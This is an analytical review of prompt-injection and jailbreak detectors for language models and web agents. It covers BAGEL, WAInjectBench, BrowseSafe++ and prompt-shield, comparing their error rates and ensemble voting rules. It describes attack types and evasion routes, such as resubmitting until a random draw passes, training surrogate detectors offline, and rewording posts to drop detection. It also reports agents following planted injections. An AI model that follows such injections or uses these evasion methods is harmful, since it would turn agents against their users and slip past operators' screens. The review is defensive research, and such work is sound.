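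### How BAGEL reaches a verdict

In the February design, BAGEL is built and run as follows.

1. The developer fine-tunes one copy of Prompt Guard 2 on each dataset, with three passes over the training portion. Hassan and colleagues call the copies "promptcops".
2. For each new prompt, the router predicts which dataset it most resembles and selects the copy trained on that dataset.
3. BAGEL picks n − 1 other copies at random.
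4. Each selected copy j outputs a probability p_j(x) that the prompt is malicious. BAGEL averages the n probabilities and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold τ.

The router is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data and then vote. It ignores what the prompt means and uses nine surface measurements:

- the length of the prompt and the average length of its words
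- the shares of whitespace, special characters, digits and capital letters
- the number of words typical of code, such as "if" and "def", and of ordinary English, such as "the" and "you"
- the Shannon entropy of its characters, H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of the text made up of character c

Entropy is low for repetitive text and high for random strings.

To set τ, the developer tries the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, then eleven values spaced more closely around the best one, and keeps whichever gives the highest F1 on a calibration set. With nine copies, the chosen τ was 0.58.

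Suppose n is 5 and the selected copies give a prompt scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.35. The average is 0.59, so BAGEL flags it. If the random draw had included a copy that gave 0.20 instead of the one that gave 0.70, the average would have been 0.49 and the prompt would have passed. After the router picks one copy, there are 70 ways to draw four of the other eight, so whether a borderline prompt passes may depend on the draw.

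The random draw makes a verdict hard to reproduce when a user complains about a blocked message. It also helps anyone who can submit a text repeatedly. If a text passes on 30% of draws, the chance that at least one of five submissions passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An operator could avoid both problems by always using the same draw for the same text, or by running all nine copies.

### Bagging and mixtures of experts

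Bagging, or bootstrap aggregating, is a method that Leo Breiman published in 1996. Lakera's *Bagging (Bootstrap Aggregating)*, a security vendor's glossary entry, gives the usual recipe. A developer draws several random samples from one dataset, with replacement, trains a model on each sample, and averages the models' outputs or lets them vote. The models differ only because chance gave them different samples, and averaging cancels some of the resulting noise. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

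ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and nine reduce it to 56%.

BAGEL doesn't resample a common dataset. Its copies differ because their developer gave them different material, and some of their errors are therefore systematic. A copy trained on jailbreaks may give low scores to a whole class of injections, and it will pull the average down every time BAGEL draws it. More averaging does not remove that kind of error. (The router, being a random forest, is closer to textbook bagging than the rest of the system.)

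BAGEL also borrows from the mixture of experts, which Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 1991. A gating network gives each expert i a weight g_i(x) for each input x, and the experts' outputs p_i(x) are combined as Σ g_i(x) p_i(x). The gate and the experts are trained together, so each expert specialises in the inputs it handles best. BAGEL's developers instead assign each classifier a dataset in advance and train the router separately. The classifier that the router picks gets no more weight than one drawn at random.

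With five copies, the score from the copy the router picks as the expert makes up only a fifth of the average. Even if that copy gives a prompt the maximum score of 1, the other four must average more than 0.475 for BAGEL to flag it. Equal weights limit the damage when the router chooses badly, but BAGEL will probably miss an attack that only one copy recognises.

### Results on the nine datasets

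The nine datasets contain 839,140 samples in total. Hassan and colleagues held out 20% of each for testing, or 167,828 samples. By their classification, four datasets include plainly harmful requests, six include jailbreaks and four include prompt injections. They list no injections in two of the datasets named for them, which is another sign that people use the term loosely.

The router identified the right dataset 80.6% of the time, but one dataset supplies 55% of the samples, so always guessing that one would be right about 55% of the time if the calibration set has the same proportions. With five classifiers, BAGEL missed 9.5% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of benign prompts. With all nine, it missed about 8.0% and flagged 5.1%. The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of attacks missed, since no prompt went on to a model or an agent.

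The BAGEL paper calls the gain from running all nine copies marginal and recommends five, which cuts computation by about 45%. But the four extra copies remove nearly a quarter of the false alarms. A busy service might well accept the extra computation for that reduction, particularly since the copies can run in parallel.

When the researchers told BAGEL which dataset each prompt came from and ran only the matching copy, it raised few false alarms but missed a great many attacks. This is puzzling, because each copy should do well on its own dataset. The problem appeared when they added the ninth and largest dataset, so the copy for that dataset may be weak. The threshold may also be a cause, since a value that suits the average of several scores may not suit the score of a single copy.

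The researchers also added the datasets one at a time, recalibrating after each addition. The F1 values appear to be for all copies running together.

| Copies | Router accuracy | Threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.69 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 95.7% | 0.66 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 0.63 | 0.939 |
| 6 | 93.5% | 0.60 | 0.922 |
| 7 | 76.1% | 0.60 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 78.3% | 0.59 | 0.923 |
| 9 | 80.6% | 0.58 | 0.938 |

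Hassan and colleagues take this as evidence that BAGEL adapts to new attacks. But at every step they tested only on datasets that some copy had already trained on. The experiment shows that adding a copy does little harm to overall performance, but it didn't test how the existing copies would have handled the new attacks before the update, which is the situation an operator faces when an attack first appears.

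The router's accuracy fell by 17 points when the seventh dataset, which includes all three kinds of attack, was added, as one would expect if the router had been recognising the formatting of particular datasets. The router learned to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and malicious and benign prompts from the same dataset have the same correct answer. The researchers' finding that five of the nine measurements were enough for 79.4% accuracy therefore doesn't support their conclusion that features such as the share of capital letters strongly indicate malicious intent.

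### The comparison with other detectors

The February paper compares the five-copy version with five other tools on the combined test set.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged | F1 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 9.5% | 6.6% | 0.922 | Jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests |
| ToxicDetector | 4.5% | 32.6% | 0.847 | Toxic prompts |
| Perspective API | 56.9% | 6.8% | 0.642 | Toxic comments |
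| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 3.8% | 0.534 | Breaches of a written safety policy |
| LastLayer | 59.8% | 17.1% | 0.519 | Structural signs of injections and jailbreaks |
| OpenAI moderation API | 88.1% | 2.4% | 0.208 | Hate, self-harm, violence and similar |

At least one of Perspective's figures is wrong. Its reported F1 is 0.642, but a detector that misses 56.9% of attacks can't have an F1 above 0.602, even with no false alarms.

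Most of the systems compared with BAGEL were built for other tasks. OpenAI's moderation API looks for subjects such as violence and self-harm, which many injections don't mention, so its 88.1% is little evidence of how well it does its intended job. The BAGEL paper makes much the same point about toxicity filters and polite jailbreaks, but still treats the table as evidence that small specialised models can replace large general ones. A closer comparison would have included other detectors trained on prompt attacks.

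The tools also ran at different false-positive rates. ShieldGemma flagged 3.8% of benign prompts and BAGEL 6.6%, so some of BAGEL's advantage may come from a looser threshold. That alone would not explain the whole gap, since BAGEL caught 90.5% of attacks and ShieldGemma 37.6%. ToxicDetector caught more attacks than BAGEL but raised about five times as many false alarms. With results at only one threshold for each tool, nobody can tell which of the two would be better at a false-positive rate of, say, 2%.

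BAGEL's copies, router and threshold were all built using the same nine datasets that supplied the test prompts, while the moderation tools had no such preparation. The February experiments also lack an obvious control, a single copy of Prompt Guard 2 fine-tuned on all nine datasets together. They instead compare BAGEL with Prompt Guard 2 without this fine-tuning, which did much worse at catching attacks. This shows that fine-tuning helps on prompts from the same datasets, but not whether training nine separate copies is more accurate than training one. Using separate copies does make updates take less compute.

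The combined scores also depend heavily on two datasets that supply 85% of the samples. The two smallest datasets together supply about 0.3%, so BAGEL could misclassify every prompt in both without visibly changing its combined F1.

BAGEL's published error rates imply that a little over half of the test prompts were malicious. On such a test, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 0.69. If only one prompt in a hundred were malicious, the same error rates would give BAGEL an F1 of only 0.21. A developer who maximises F1 on a half-malicious calibration set will also choose a lower threshold than one who uses a realistic share of attacks, and will get more false alarms as a result.

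Hassan and colleagues multiply 86 million parameters by five to get 430 million for BAGEL. According to the model card for Prompt Guard 2's predecessor, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the 86 million covers only the model's backbone, and the table that turns word fragments into numbers has another 192 million parameters. If Prompt Guard 2 has a table of the same size, five full copies hold about 1.4 billion parameters. Looking up a table takes little computation, so BAGEL may still be fast, but it needs more memory than the 430 million figure suggests.

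### Datasets BAGEL had never seen

Random held-out samples come from the same collections as the training data, so they share its formatting, sources and often its templates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how much this inflates the scores of classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the activations of four language models. It compares ordinary tests, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with tests on a dataset left out of training entirely. The ordinary tests overstated performance by 8 to 16 percentage points, and by as much as 25 points on individual datasets.

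A likely reason appears in the same study. Using a model's raw activations, a simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, and the features that identified the dataset partly overlapped with those that identified attacks. A detector can therefore learn the traits of a dataset and appear to have learned what an attack looks like. BAGEL's design makes this more likely because each copy trains on a single dataset.

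For the October version, Hassan and colleagues built a new test set from datasets they hadn't used for training or calibration. BAGEL's F1 was 0.757 with five copies. With a router, which is now optional, F1 was 0.772 and the total size was smaller, at 324 million parameters by the paper's count. Because both the system and the test had changed, the drop from 0.922 doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar data alone. But *When Benchmarks Lie* would predict a drop, and the later test is much more useful to an operator.

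The revised claims are also more modest. BAGEL now outperforms the moderation APIs and "most" of the other baselines, whereas in the February paper it had the highest F1 of all. How good an F1 of 0.757 is depends again on the share of test prompts that are malicious. If that share were 61%, a screen that flagged every prompt would score about the same, and with a larger share it would score higher.

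### Nine copies of one model

Fine-tuning changes what each of the nine copies of Prompt Guard 2 responds to, but they all keep the same architecture and start with the same knowledge, so they probably share blind spots. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that BAGEL's ability to adapt relies on Prompt Guard 2 having already learned about the relevant classes of attack, and that a fundamentally new class might require retraining the base model. They don't report how often the copies make the same mistakes.

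Research on detecting AI-generated images suggests that detectors with the same architecture tend to make similar errors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an ensemble of three detectors, one of which contributes three separately trained versions of the same design. Two of those versions were the least diverse pair in the system, and the independent errors came from differences in architecture. This result is only suggestive for detectors that screen prompts. For prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues mapped the errors of SCOUT's detectors and found that different kinds of detector can make different errors. Some missed attacks inside long structured texts, while another raised false alarms across ordinary benign ones.

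appleroll-research's *PromptForest*, an open-source project, combines three detectors that differ more than BAGEL's do: a Prompt Guard model, a classifier called Vijil Dome built on a different language model, and a set of decision trees that work on embeddings. It takes an average weighted towards the more accurate members and also reports their disagreement, as twice the standard deviation of their scores, capped at 1. (BAGEL's two draws in the example above would get 0.44 and 0.51, so an operator using this measure might have sent both to a slower check.) In the developer's own benchmark, PromptForest was right on 90.1% of prompts and a single larger model, Sentinel v2, on 97.3%. PromptForest was faster, and less confident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 0.64 in its mistakes compared with 0.76. Variety among the members didn't make up for the accuracy of a stronger model,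 though the project gives no separate false-positive rate, so the comparison is incomplete.

### Conversations, new attacks and adaptive attackers

The February paper tested only isolated prompts and listed conversations as a limitation, since a user can spread a malicious request over several messages that each look harmless. The October version adds a conversation test, on which BAGEL's F1 was 0.660. The researchers report that this beat methods with billions of parameters, but it is well below BAGEL's score on single prompts.

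They also point out that each new copy needs a large and representative set of examples. BAGEL can rely only on its existing copies until someone has collected enough examples of a new attack. Fine-tuning a small model is quick, so gathering and labelling the data probably causes most of the delay.

Hassan and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to BAGEL. Meta warns that adversaries may develop attacks to get past Prompt Guard 2, and nothing in BAGEL's design removes that risk. The random draw keeps an attacker from knowing which copies will judge a given text. But the base model and the datasets are public, so an attacker could train similar copies and practise against all nine without any failed attempts appearing in the operator's logs.

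## WAInjectBench, voting rules tested on web content

BAGEL's developers didn't report how much its copies' errors overlap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran quite different detectors on the same samples in *WAInjectBench*, so readers can work out from the results how much those detectors' errors overlap. The benchmark is for web agents, which browse sites, click links and fill in forms for a user. They first posted it in October 2025, and it is due to appear at a security workshop in November 2026.

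### Attacks and matching benign content

A web agent may read a page as text, as a screenshot, or both. Liu and colleagues collected samples of six published attacks and split the text into segments such as comments, emails and form labels.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | Text segments | With an explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | A product image that leads a captioning model to write a misleading caption | 298 | 94 |
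| EIA | An extra form field that collects personal data | 248 | 62 |
| Pop-up | A pop-up window | 216 | 216 |
| WASP | A forum post or a report on a code-hosting site | 84 | 84 |
| VPI | A pop-up, email or message | 145 | 145 |
| WebInject | Small changes to the pixels of a page | none | none |

Two annotators agreed that 601 of the 991 malicious segments contain an explicit instruction. The other 390 mislead the agent without openly telling it to do anything. The image set has 2,022 malicious images, mostly screenshots of attacked pages, and 948 benign ones.

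The 2,707 benign segments come from the same categories as the malicious ones: 806 comments and reports, 173 emails and messages, 226 image captions and 1,502 pieces of interface text. If the benign segments were encyclopedia articles instead, a detector could do well just by recognising pop-ups, and its false-positive rate would not show how often it flags harmless ones. False-positive rates can vary widely with the type of benign text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% and 67% of the harmless tool results in two simulated agent environments.

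The matching is only by category. The benign emails and text messages come from public collections made for spam filtering, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these may not resemble what a web agent reads.

### How the text detectors work

Known-answer detection, which goes back to a 2022 social media post, checks whether a text can keep a language model from doing a simple task. The screen generates a random string that the attacker doesn't know. It then prompts a separate model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being screened. If the reply lacks the string, the model has presumably followed something in the text instead, and the screen flags the text.

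DataSentinel uses the same check but fine-tunes the model that performs it. The training is a game between the detector and a simulated attacker. In outline, it looks for

min_θ max_z L(θ, z)

where θ stands for the detector's parameters, z for an injected text, and L for a loss that is high when the injection succeeds undetected. The attacker's step searches for the z that does most damage to the current detector, and the detector's step adjusts θ against it. The method needs only benign texts for training, because the game generates the attacks.

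PromptArmor is a language-model judge. In this test it was GPT-4o with a short prompt that described prompt injection and told the model to answer 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise.

The embedding classifier is trained on embeddings of labelled texts. The fifth detector, Prompt Guard, belongs to the same Meta model family as BAGEL's base model.

Most of the image detectors follow the same patterns. Liu and colleagues prompted two models that can read images, GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, to judge each image. They also fine-tuned a copy of LLaVA as a classifier and trained another classifier on embeddings from CLIP, an image encoder. The fifth detector, JailGuard, makes several altered copies of an image and compares a model's responses to them. It flags the image if the responses differ a lot, on the theory that a delicately tuned attack will stop working when the image is altered.

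### Any-flag and majority voting

The preprint gives separate rates for each attack and each category of benign content. The following totals for text come from converting those rates to counts and adding them up.

| Text detector or rule | Attacks detected (of 991) | Benign segments flagged (of 2,707) |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0 | 3 (0.1%) |
| Embedding classifier | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard | 92 (9.3%) | 11 (0.4%) |
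| DataSentinel | 180 (18.2%) | 29 (1.1%) |
| PromptArmor | 274 (27.6%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Any detector flags | 305 (30.8%) | 46 (1.7%) |
| Majority (three of five) | 56 to 66 (about 6%) | 0 |

And for images:

| Image detector or rule | Attacks detected (of 2,022) | Benign images flagged (of 948) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, prompted | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP embedding classifier | 128 (6.3%) | 21 (2.2%) |
| JailGuard | 137 (6.8%) | 43 (4.5%) |
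| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 421 (20.8%) | 88 (9.3%) |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 771 (38.1%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Any detector flags | 992 (49.1%) | 149 (15.7%) |
| Majority (three of five) | at most 162 (8.0%) | at most 2 (0.2%) |

The majority rows are calculated from the individual and any-flag rates, which allow only a narrow range of values. Two of the five text detectors caught no attacks, so a majority needs all three of the others to agree. Prompt Guard caught none of the WASP and VPI segments, and DataSentinel caught none of the pop-ups, so a majority vote misses all of these. It catches most of the EIA segments with explicit instructions and at most nine captions.

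A majority vote was unlikely to do well here. Besides uncorrelated errors, a vote needs voters that are each right more often than a random guess, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Each of these detectors misses most attacks, so a vote among them tends to miss the attack too, and the four weaker detectors can outvote the best one when it is right.

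The any-flag rule catches more attacks than any single detector, but the gain is small for text. Compared with PromptArmor alone, it caught 31 more attacks and flagged 43 more benign segments. About one segment in four in this test set is malicious. If only one in a thousand were, the four extra detectors would catch about three more attacks per 100,000 segments and raise nearly 1,600 more false alarms.

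These are also rates per segment, and a page has many segments. Liu and colleagues work this out for comments and reports, where the any-flag rule flagged 2.48% of benign segments and a page has 6.7 segments on average. If false alarms are independent,

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 = 15.5%

of harmless pages would contain at least one. The same formula gives 1.7% for PromptArmor alone.

On images, the any-flag rule caught 221 attacks that GPT-4o had missed, a larger gain than on text, but it also flagged 147 more benign images. Liu and colleagues call the increase in false positives slight. That is fair for text, but the rule flagged 19.5% of benign screenshots, and few users would accept an agent that refused to read about one page in five.

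A different threshold would not make the weakest members effective. The published version gives the area under the ROC curve for the detectors that output a score, and the text embedding classifier (0.52) and JailGuard (0.53) are barely better than random ranking.

### What independent errors would predict

The detectors' overall rates can be put into the formula for independent errors and compared with what the any-flag rule achieved.

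| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Any flag, as measured | 30.8% | 49.1% |
| Any flag, if errors were independent across the whole test set | 46.3% | 57.2% |
| Any flag, if errors were independent within each kind of attack | 32.1% | 50.0% |

For text, the measured gain over the best detector is 3 points, compared with almost 19 if errors were independent. The last row applies the formula separately to each kind of attack, keeping explicit and non-explicit text apart, and adds up the results. This lowers the prediction to within about a point of the measured figure for both text and images, so the overlap arises almost entirely because the detectors do well on the same kinds of attack and badly on the same kinds. Among the VPI emails, for example, PromptArmor caught 17 of 31 and DataSentinel caught 12. Together they caught 22, which is what independent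 errors would give.

Captions with explicit instructions are an exception. PromptArmor flagged 38 of the 94, and Prompt Guard and DataSentinel flagged none outside those 38.

Overlap helped the majority rule for the same reason it hurt the any-flag rule. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all three working text detectors would have flagged the same attack only 0.5% of the time, or in about five of the 991 attacks.

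False alarms show no such clustering. The any-flag rule flagged 46 benign segments, which equals the sum of the individual detectors' false alarms, so no two detectors flagged the same benign segment. Requiring two flags would therefore have raised no false alarms on this data, and it would have caught between 175 and 185 attacks. DataSentinel alone caught 180 with 29 false alarms. PromptArmor is still the better choice for most purposes, since it caught about 90 more attacks than the two-flag rule and raised three false alarms.

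Some designs rely on independence explicitly. *Beyond Over-Refusal* proposes a screen in which detectors on different layers of one model vote, and derives a limit on its false-positive rate:

Q ≤ exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

Here L is the number of voters, Γ the number of votes needed, and β the false-positive rate of a single voter. The limit shrinks exponentially as L grows, provided the errors are approximately independent, but it is of little use for small ensembles. With five voters, three votes needed and a β of 0.34%, the average for these text detectors, the limit is 2.8%, which is higher than the any-flag rule's actual false-positive rate. With fifty voters it would be negligible, but fifty layers of one model all process the same text and are unlikely to err independently. The formula also covers only false alarms, while the errors that overlapped on WAInjectBench were missed attacks.

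### Attacks without explicit instructions

The text attacks that are hardest to detect are mostly those that contain no instruction. The any-flag rule caught 48% of the segments with an explicit instruction (288 of 601) and 4% of those without one (17 of 390). All 17 were captions, and Prompt Guard flagged all of them. None of the five detectors caught any of the 186 EIA segments without an instruction.

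Known-answer detection and DataSentinel flag a text when a model follows an instruction in it, but a false statement about a product contains no instruction. PromptArmor's prompt mentions injections and malicious instructions, so a judge model following it may pass a text that only misinforms. Adding more detectors built around instructions would not catch these attacks either.

An explicit instruction doesn't guarantee detection either. The text detectors together caught three of the 216 pop-up segments. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extra text that obscures the instruction. When they reworded the WASP posts by hand to be less detectable, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (The preprint gives 61% for the original posts, so the starting point is itself uncertain.)

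*Passing the Test You Trained On* suggests that such gaps aren't limited to these five detectors. The BIPIA benchmark includes injections that tell a model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, a detector trained on BIPIA material caught 93% of these injections. The next best caught 39%, and no other detector or judge tested caught more than 20%.

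Training on the missing attacks seems to help only with the attacks used in training. When Liu and colleagues trained detectors on samples of a single attack, detection of that attack often improved, with minimal effect on the others.

Using screenshots instead of text helped more. GPT-4o caught 0.9% of the pop-ups when it read their text and 75% when it saw screenshots of the pages. A pop-up greatly changes how a page looks, even if its wording is innocuous. For WASP, the rate rose from 61% to 93%. Liu and colleagues didn't test a combination of text and image detectors, though the two clearly miss different attacks, at least among pop-ups.

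The image ensemble did poorly on attacks that change only pixels a person wouldn't notice. Under the any-flag rule, it flagged 11% of WebInject screenshots and 14% of VWA-Adv screenshots but 19.5% of benign ones, so a flag is not evidence of either attack.

### The same page in different views

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of a page's form on a much larger scale. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, or at Purdue University. Their October 2026 benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the pairs use injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The pages in each pair differ only in that one contains an injection, so they are matched much more closely than the pages in WAInjectBench.

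Each page comes in four views: HTML, Markdown (a plainer text format), a screenshot, and the accessibility tree, a simplified outline made for assistive software such as screen readers. Chen and colleagues checked that the injection was present in every view.

They prompted sixteen language models to act as judges on 9,175 test pairs. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pairs from the benchmark. Its text version has 0.8 billion parameters and minimises

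½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

where f is the detector's score, x⁺ the attacked page and x⁻ its clean twin. The first part is the usual classification loss (binary cross-entropy). The second part penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its twin by a margin of about m. Because everything else on the two pages is identical, the detector can lower this penalty only by responding to the injection.

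The table gives detection rates, calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates, with the share of benign pages flagged after the slash.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% / 1.4% | 93.8% / 7.4% | 91.9% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% / 14.3% | 96.7% / 15.1% | 96.1% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% / 21.0% | 97.1% / 21.2% | 96.8% / 19.1% |
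| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76.7% / 17.3% | 60.5% / 11.4% | 69.1% / 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6% / 30.3% | 62.0% / 14.8% | 73.7% / 35.0% |

The strongest general models detect nearly all attacks but flag one in every five to seven harmless pages. On HTML, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of benign pages but detected about 80% of attacks. From screenshots alone, the best prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, detected 83% of attacks and flagged 28% of benign pages. The screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard detected 93% of attacks and flagged 6% of benign pages.

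Two features of the benchmark probably make these results look better than they should. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pairs from the same collection as the test data. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each classify every page twice, and kept a page only if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an injection. The data therefore contains few attacks that such models tend to miss, and GPT-5.5 is also one of the detectors under test.

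A weaker judge can miss an injection in one view and catch it in another. GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% in at least one of the three text views. Based on the published figures, the attacks divide roughly as follows:

| Text views in which GPT-OSS flagged the attack | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| All three | 50% |
| Two | 21% |
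| One | 16% |
| None | 12% |

If the model's errors in the three views were independent, it would have missed fewer than 3% of attacks in all three. But it read the same injection each time, so its errors probably overlap a good deal. DeepSeek gained about 9 points from the any-view rule, reaching roughly 86%.

An any-view rule catches more attacks, but it also flags every benign page that any single view would flag, so its false-positive rate for GPT-OSS is at least 35%. It also triples the number of model calls. Requiring at least two views to flag a page would catch about 71% of attacks, slightly fewer than the HTML view alone, so it would be worth considering only if it removed a large share of the false alarms.

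Across the tested models, detection was about 4 points lower on Markdown than on HTML for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions, and 14 to 16 points lower for three less blunt kinds. An operator who tests a screen on HTML and then runs it on Markdown could miss that loss, since the average across attacks would hide much of it.

Chen and colleagues also gave fifteen of the models the attacked pages as part of a normal browsing task. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate screening call can therefore stop many attacks even if it uses the agent's own model, although the remaining 26% would get past both the screen and the agent. BrowseSafe-Guard reduced the share of successful attacks on a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent only from 94% to 84% when the attacker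 revised each injection using feedback from the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task.

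## prompt-shield, an engine of unlike detectors

Most of the text detectors in WAInjectBench looked for explicit instructions, so they tended to miss the same attacks. prompt-shield, an open-source screen, combines detectors that look for different signs, such as known phrases, a change in writing style, or repeated attempts from one source. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the paper that describes it, argues that an attacker then needs one text that gets past every detector, which should be harder than getting past one improved detector.

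The paper is a preprint by an independent developer, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, who tests his own tool. Version 4.0, from July 2026, describes an engine with 34 detectors. The tool is unrelated to PromptShield, a detector by Jacob and colleagues, and to Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

### Rules and a classifier

Most of the detectors are rules written as regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a certain form. Some look for attempts to override the system prompt or make the model reveal it. Others decode disguised text, recognise injections in ten languages or check for suspicious links. The 34 detectors also include a few for things that aren't attacks, such as personal data and topics the operator has banned.

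Munirathinam tested the rules alone on three public collections of attacks that he hadn't used to design them, and they caught 5,218 of 8,276 attacks (63%). They did best on data theft, catching about 99% of attacks, and caught about 92% of those that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions. One of the collections, InjecAgent, consists of tool results with planted instructions. The rules caught 39% of its 510 attacks that aim to cause direct harm. InjecAgent also includes 510 attacks of this kind with an explicit override added, and the rules caught all of them.

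The detectors also caught all 1,088 of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks. One of the detectors responsible looks for personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers, according to the project's download page, *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*. Many harmless tool results also contain such data, but the test included no harmless results, so it doesn't show how many the engine would block.

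The semantic classifier is ProtectAI v2, the DeBERTa model that flagged 67% of harmless tool results in one simulated agent environment. It is meant to catch attacks whose wording the rules don't recognise. But in prompt-shield's own benchmarks, using both often caught no more attacks than using one alone. On 200 attacks built from the templates of Open-Prompt-Injection, a 2024 benchmark, the engine caught 128 with or without the classifier. On 60 attacks from another public set, deepset/prompt-injections, the rules and the classifier together caught 22, the same as the classifier alone.

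The engine also stores embeddings of the attacks it detects and flags new texts that resemble them. A false alarm can enter this store and cause further false alarms until someone reports it. The newest detector adds decoy tools to the agent's tool list. No normal task needs them, so a call to one suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. By then the model has read the malicious text, so the decoys mainly serve as an alarm.

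### How the engine combines scores

Each detector that fires reports a confidence between 0 and 1. If c is the highest confidence and k is the number of detectors that fired, the engine computes

risk = min(1, c + 0.05 · (k − 1))

and by default blocks the text if the risk reaches 0.7. prompt-shield's page for an earlier release gives the example of three detectors that each report 0.65. The risk is 0.75, so the engine blocks a text that no single detector would have blocked.

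This is close to an any-flag rule, because one confident detector is enough and the others can't outvote it. The bonus also counts every extra detector as new evidence, even when two rules have matched the same phrase. *Beyond Pattern Matching* acknowledges that the formula ignores each detector's reliability and counts related signals twice. It proposes replacing the formula with a prediction market, in which detectors bet on whether a text is an attack and those with better records have more influence. A detector's record would be its Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the attack probability it gave and y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives a harmless text a probability of 0.9 scores 0.81 on it, while one that gives 0.3 scores 0.09. Nobody has built this market yet, and it would need a history of correctly labelled traffic.

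An engine that flags a text whenever any of its detectors does will repeat the false alarms of its worst detector. In prompt-shield's comparison on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, the ProtectAI v2 classifier alone raised 147 false alarms (43.4%) and prompt-shield raised 3 (0.9%). If prompt-shield had been running the classifier, it should have flagged nearly everything that the classifier flagged with confidence. The 0.9% therefore almost certainly describes the engine with its classifier off, and a separate test with the classifier off produced the same 3 flags. The advertised speeds suggest that the classifier was also off in the project's headline comparison, because an engine that ran it on every text couldn't process 555 texts a second when the classifier alone manages 15.

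In that headline comparison, prompt-shield caught 92.3% of attacks with no false alarms. The page lists the test set as 54 attacks and 15 harmless prompts, but the percentages for all five tools fit 39 attacks, which with the 15 harmless prompts would make 54 in total. Fifteen harmless prompts are too few to measure a false-positive rate, because a screen that flags 10% of harmless prompts would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 15.

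### Aligning a text with known attacks

The alignment detector in prompt-shield looks for reworded versions of known attacks. It applies the Smith-Waterman algorithm to words. The algorithm, published in 1981, finds similar stretches in two biological sequences even after mutations have changed them. The detector compares each text with 187 stored attack phrases and uses 15 groups of synonyms. A matching word adds 3 points and a synonym adds 2. An unrelated word in place of the expected one subtracts 1 point, as does skipping a word in either sequence.

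Let H(i, j) be the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the stored phrase a and word j of the new text b. Then

H(i, j) = max{ 0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(aᵢ, bⱼ), H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1 }

where s is the score for pairing two words. The zero lets an alignment start anywhere, so unrelated text before the match costs nothing. The alignment's score is the largest H.

As a harmless example of the arithmetic, suppose the stored phrase is "open the front door", and the synonym groups pair "open" with "unlock" and "door" with "gate". The text "please unlock the old front gate" aligns with the stored phrase as follows.

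| Stored phrase | open | the | (skip) | front | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text | unlock | the | old | front | gate |
| Points | +2 | +3 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Running total | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The detector normalises the score by length. If it divides by the highest possible score, which is 12 for a four-word phrase, the result is 0.75. The detector flags anything above 0.6, so it would flag this text, while a rule that looked for the exact phrase would miss it.

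Munirathinam measured what alignment adds with an ablation, comparing the engine with and without alignment. The classifier was off throughout. He counted a text as flagged if the engine flagged or blocked it or gave it a risk of at least 0.5. The normal threshold is 0.7, so some of these texts would normally pass. Each cell gives the attacks caught, then the harmless texts flagged.

| Test set | Attacks / harmless texts | Rules alone | Rules and alignment |
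|---|---|---|---|
| deepset/prompt-injections | 60 / 56 | 1 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| NotInject | 0 / 339 | – / 3 | – / 13 |
| LLMail-Inject (sample) | 1,000 / 0 | 978 / – | 980 / – |
| AgentHarm | 176 / 176 | 44 / 56 | 44 / 56 |
| AgentDojo | 35 / 97 | 17 / 11 | 18 / 14 |
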